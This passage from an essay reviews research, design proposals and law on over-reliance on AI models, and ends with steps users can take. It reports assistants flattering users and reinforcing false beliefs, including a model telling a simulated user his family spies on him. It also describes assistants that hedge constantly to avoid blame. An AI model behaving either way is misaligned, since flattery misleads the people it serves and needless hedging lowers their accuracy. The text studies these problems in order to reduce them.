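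Some readers even find a disclaimer reassuring. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), one participant said it made the AI seem aware of its limits, which increased their confidence. Participants rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.11 when it appeared above an AI answer and 3.12 when there was no disclaimer, so the ratings must partly reflect something other than the disclaimer.

Specific warnings look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people catch its errors in three areas. For example, a note above a summary of a drug trial could read, "Check which patients the trial excluded."

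Training users does not fully protect them either. NEJM Clinician describes a trial with 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received GPT-4o suggestions with planted errors scored lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received correct suggestions. Because all the doctors had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the course helped.

### Stated uncertainty and links to sources

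An assistant can also say when it is unsure. Wording such as "I'm not certain, but" can make people rely less on an answer, according to earlier research cited in *Is That Clear?* (2026). Whether this helps depends on which answers the assistant hedges. Suppose again that an assistant gets 90 of 100 questions right and the user would get 70 right alone. If it hedges on ten answers, five of them wrong, and the user replaces all ten with her own, her expected score rises from 90 to 92. If it hedges on 30 answers to catch the same five errors, and she replaces all 30, her expected score drops to 86. An assistant that hedges constantly to avoid blame therefore makes its users worse off.

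Blanchard and colleagues found that links to sources tend to reduce reliance on wrong answers, while explanations alone can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. They think sources make answers easier to check, whereas an explanation can make an answer feel complete without helping users check it.

By the same reasoning, a link should open the exact passage that supports a claim. An average AI Overview makes 13 claims. If checking each one took 15 seconds, the whole check would take just over three minutes, compared with 24 minutes to read eight cited pages. The reviewed studies tested sources in general, so the extra benefit of exact links is an inference. Exact links also don't show what a summary left out, and a passage can mislead when read out of context. Another drawback, mentioned in *Is That Clear?*, is that people who see sources may ask fewer follow-up questions.

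### Answering before the assistant does

A "cognitive forcing function" is a design feature that makes people think before they can accept a suggestion. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several on 199 Americans. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI suggested answers, a quarter of them wrong. Some people immediately saw the suggestion with an explanation. Others had to answer first, wait for the suggestion or ask for it.

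| Chose the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion at once | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Thinking first cut the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted from 64% to 48%. They regained less than half of the accuracy they had lost to bad advice, and their overall score barely changed. The figures imply that people made to think first were right about 67% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 72% for the others, so they also rejected some good advice. The forcing methods did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than simply waiting.

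A newer experiment suggests that answering first helps only when people have enough time. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), 393 people played city councillors deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water it had contaminated. They had seven documents and either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay, and most groups also had a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Essays gained points for valid arguments, references to documents and comments on whether a source was trustworthy.

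| Access to the chatbot | Average score, 10 minutes | Average score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| At the start only | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| At the end only | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With 10 minutes, people did significantly better if they had the chatbot from the start than if they had it only at the end. With 30 minutes, people with late access did better, but those differences could be due to chance. The clearer benefit of late access was that, with 30 minutes, people who worked alone and then consulted the chatbot wrote significantly less one-sided essays than people who never had it, with about as many arguments. Eight of them had argued only against the offer before asking the chatbot, then added an average of about two arguments in its favour.

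The question an assistant asks can also affect how much users over-rely on it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI system's plan for a piece of writing. Asking them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without making the task feel harder. Also asking what would happen if a step changed brought no further improvement.

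### Assistants that withhold the answer

Learning modes go further by replacing the finished answer with questions or hints. The tutoring chatbot in Turkey worked this way and removed most of the harm to pupils' exam results. ChatGPT's study mode, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, also guides students with questions.

In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) had 24 participants write short paragraphs with ordinary ChatGPT, with no AI and with six deliberately awkward chatbots. Participants later recalled about 78% of what they had written with one of the six, which only asked questions, compared with 38% for ordinary ChatGPT and 88% for writing alone.

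However, they took about six minutes per paragraph instead of three, longer than they took without AI. Someone who only wants to remember what they write may do better to close the assistant. The chatbot that made people draft an answer first caused the smallest rise in frustration but did not improve recall. The study had few participants and short tasks, so it is better evidence about frustration than about learning.

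### Do people choose the harder version?

People often avoid features meant to reduce dependence when they can. In Liu and colleagues' larger experiment on fractions, most people who had an assistant used it mainly for answers, though they could have asked for hints. In Chen and Gero's study, one chatbot required prompts of at least 20 words, and someone met this minimum by typing strings of repeated letters. A student can also switch off study mode halfway through her homework.

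Users' opinions are also a poor guide to which feature to build. Participants in Ghosh and colleagues' study thought the question about changing a step was more helpful, but the question about assumptions worked better. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people who trusted the AI more and liked using it more did worse when it was wrong.

An optional slower mode will therefore tend to reach people who already want to think for themselves. Making it compulsory would reach everyone, but it would delay people who need a quick fact, and some users would switch to another assistant. A sensible compromise is to ask users once whether they want to learn a subject or just finish a task, then make the slower mode the default for subjects they want to learn, while letting them turn it off.

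### Scoring what users believe later

Developers could also change what they train the model to achieve. Instead of asking whether a user liked an answer, they could test whether it made her beliefs more accurate. Suppose she gives a claim a probability of p₀ before a conversation and p₁ a week later, and let t be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The improvement is

(p₀ − t)² − (p₁ − t)².

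If a user's confidence in a false claim falls from 60% to 20%, the assistant scores 0.6² − 0.2² = 0.32. If flattery raises her confidence to 90% instead, the assistant scores 0.6² − 0.9² = −0.45, even if she enjoyed the conversation. To measure dependence, the developer could ask her to solve a similar problem without the assistant a month later.

A company could do this to compare two versions of an assistant. It would need about 8,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in later accuracy from 70% to 72%, which is feasible for ChatGPT, with more than a billion users. But people who answer a quiz a month later may differ from those who ignore it, and the quiz needs questions with known answers. Using the results to train an assistant is harder still, because training needs a score for individual replies. If a user's opinion of a drug changes over a month, the cause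 could be the assistant, her doctor or a newspaper.

Where there is no correct answer, developers could ask users some time later whether they still think the advice was good. Forethought's *Design Sketches: Angels-on-the-Shoulder* (2026) suggests this for systems that recommend articles and videos, with users rating some items a few days later. Forethought admits that people may struggle to judge in hindsight what was useful, and that building a good system may require data that only a good system could collect. It proposes combining occasional detailed interviews with data that are easier to gather.

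Having users rate advice later doesn't solve distortion, though. Most Claude users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs expressed no regret, and many would presumably still approve a month later. A company that trained its assistant for later approval might even produce more durable persuasion. Users would need to see the best opposing evidence, chosen by someone other than the assistant, before rating the advice.

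The companies' published rules already cover parts of this aim. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. OpenAI's Model Spec says its models should not flatter users or agree with them all the time. Anthropic's testing tool Petri has one model play a user while another grades the conversation for faults such as sycophancy and encouraging delusions. Such a test can catch a model that tells a simulated user his family is spying on him, but it can't measure what real users believe a month later.

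### Tools that advise people as they read and decide

Forethought's sketches describe five tools that would help people make decisions they later endorse. One recommends things to read and watch, one teaches, and one coaches, mostly by asking questions. The other two deal most directly with decisions.

"Deep briefing" would compile a report like those a team of analysts might prepare for a minister. For someone choosing a hospital, it would ask what matters to them, set out the options from several points of view, mark how certain each point is, and let them expand any part. A "guardian angel" would watch a person's email, documents and calendar and step in before a likely mistake, for example by suggesting that they wait until morning to send an angry message.

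A companion piece, Forethought's *Design Sketches: Collective Epistemics*, proposes tools that flag misleading sentences and show how reliable a speaker has been on a subject. It also proposes a "pedantic mode" in which an assistant avoids even ambiguously misleading statements. These tools would reduce distortion more directly than a warning does, because they point to a particular sentence.

Forethought thinks basic versions are already possible but that reliability is a problem. Suppose one email in 200 is a serious mistake, and the guardian angel catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of harmless emails. Only about one warning in 12 would be justified, and users would soon learn to ignore them. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research on such "alert fatigue" among doctors. It also cites work suggesting that forcing people to think can sometimes make them rely more on automation.

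Forethought acknowledges that the people who would benefit most from such tools may also be the least likely to use them, because reflection requires some willingness to change one's mind. It suggests starting with customers who already want to avoid expensive errors, such as financial firms. That may produce good tools, but lonely teenagers would be the last to get them.

### A model that emulates its user

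*Guardian Angels* (Branwen, 2026) uses the same name for a very different idea. Gwern Branwen, a writer who has founded a startup to pursue this idea, argues that ordinary assistants serve the companies that own them, which profit from advertising, subscriptions and eventually replacing the user. Branwen proposes giving each person a separate model, trained to share that person's values, preferences and personality.

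Branwen proposes a model that would learn from the user's emails, chats and other writing. Developers would keep updating its internal settings instead of giving it short notes about the user. When the model was unsure what the user wanted, it would ask, then train on the answer so it wouldn't have to ask again. It would also screen incoming messages for scams and propaganda. Branwen wants developers to treat engagement as something to reduce, and wants the model's questions to fall over time to a few difficult ones a day. As of mid-2026, Branwen recommends designing for a price above $1,000 a month, so the first users would be executives and researchers.

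If users paid for a model that worked only for them, the company providing it would have less commercial reason to flatter them or sell their attention, but they might not become less dependent on it. Branwen wants people to decide what is worth doing and leave most of the work to the model, but a writer who stops drafting essays may lose the ability to judge them.

The larger danger is that the model will repeat its user's errors. Suppose a man is wrong about 20% of yes-or-no questions. If he consults an independent adviser who is wrong 10% of the time, and they agree, the chance that both are wrong is

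(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 2.7%.

Suppose a user is wrong on 20% of questions and consults a model that gives the same answer whenever the user is right and repeats 90% of the user's errors. The chance that an agreed answer is wrong is then 0.18/0.98, or about 18%. The model's agreement has barely reduced the chance of error, but it may well make the user more confident. Bensal and colleagues found that notes about a user's mistaken views can lead a model to repeat them.

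Branwen wants the model to help users develop their ideas and morals, and to produce better work than they would alone. The model could also emulate other people, so a user could ask what a critic would think. But Branwen's principle of "mental sovereignty" rules out guidance that does not derive from the user. A man who believes his family is spying on him might never ask what a critic would think, and if the model also screened his messages, it might hide the ones that would correct him.

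The proposal is much stronger for values than for facts. Only the user can say how much nausea he would accept for a slightly longer life, so a model that has learned his priorities could save him a lot of explaining. But whether antibiotics cure flu does not depend on his priorities. A safer design would use the personal model to work out what he wants and an independent model, with sources, to establish what is true.

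### What the law reaches

A duty of loyalty would address the commercial motive directly by requiring companies to put users' interests before their own, as trustees and lawyers must already do for their clients. *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (Richards and Hartzog, 2021) proposes such a duty for companies that people trust with their data. It would forbid a company to train its assistant to recommend buying a new laptop over deleting old programs because the sale earns more. *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (Khan and Pozen, 2019) objects to this kind of duty because directors also owe duties to shareholders, which conflict with users' interests when profits depend on advertising. A duty of loyalty would also do little about honest mistakes, and courts might struggle to decide whether flattery is disloyal to a user who asks for it.

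Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban could cover an assistant designed to pressure vulnerable people into ruinous purchases. It probably would not cover a summary that leaves out a side effect, and lawyers could dispute whether flattery that emerges from training is "purposefully" manipulative.

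Article 50 of the same law requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. This prevents one kind of deception but probably does little to reduce the system's influence on them, since Cheng and colleagues found that labelling a sycophantic reply as AI-written did not weaken its effect on people's judgement.

American consumer-protection law is broader. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices, which mislead reasonable consumers about something important. It can also act against unfair practices, which cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the benefits. If ads influenced ChatGPT's answers despite OpenAI's promise that they wouldn't, the FTC could treat that promise as deceptive. A gradual loss of skill would be a harder case, because the agency would have to prove the injury and show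 that users couldn't reasonably have avoided it.

In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer-protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). A subpoena is not a finding of wrongdoing, and the reported requests focus more on safety incidents than on everyday reliance on assistants.

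Existing advertising rules also apply to assistants. EU law prohibits companies from hiding paid placement in search results, and the FTC treats advertisements disguised as ordinary content as deceptive. These rules cover secret payments for recommendations, but they are much less likely to cover a model that has learned from users' clicks to steer conversations towards shopping, because no advertiser has paid for any particular answer.

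A disclaimer also doesn't reliably protect a business that uses a chatbot. Blanchard and colleagues point out that Air Canada had to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. They also cite courts that have punished lawyers for filing citations invented by AI systems. These cases give organisations a reason to check what an assistant produces, but they don't help someone who never discovers the error.

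### Using an assistant on a subject that matters

Readers can take these steps themselves without waiting for companies or courts to act. The evidence for the steps comes from separate experiments, some of them small, and following all of them is worth the time only when a mistake would be serious.

1. **Write down your own answer first, if you have time.** Include how sure you are. People made to think before accepting advice took fewer wrong suggestions, but with only ten minutes, those who used the chatbot from the start did better.
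2. **Ask a neutral question in a new conversation with memory turned off.** "Does this supplement help people sleep?" gives the assistant less to agree with than "This supplement works, doesn't it?" Models can defer to opinions they find in a conversation or in their notes.
3. **Ask for the best case against your view.** Late use of a chatbot made people's essays less one-sided. Asking for considerations instead of a verdict also leaves the decision to you, although there is little evidence yet that this improves decisions.
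4. **Open the source for any claim that would change your decision.** About one claim in nine in Google's AI Overviews lacked proper support. Check who took part in a study and who was excluded, since summaries often drop such limits. If the source is short, read it before the summary, because summaries influence people more when they come first.
5. **Get one piece of evidence that did not come through the assistant.** A pharmacist or a sceptical friend will do. In simulations of false beliefs growing through conversation, the user had no other source of information.
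6. **Close the assistant and explain the answer from memory.** Then try a similar problem alone. Recalling the answer will help you remember it, and you will find out whether you understood it or only recognised it.
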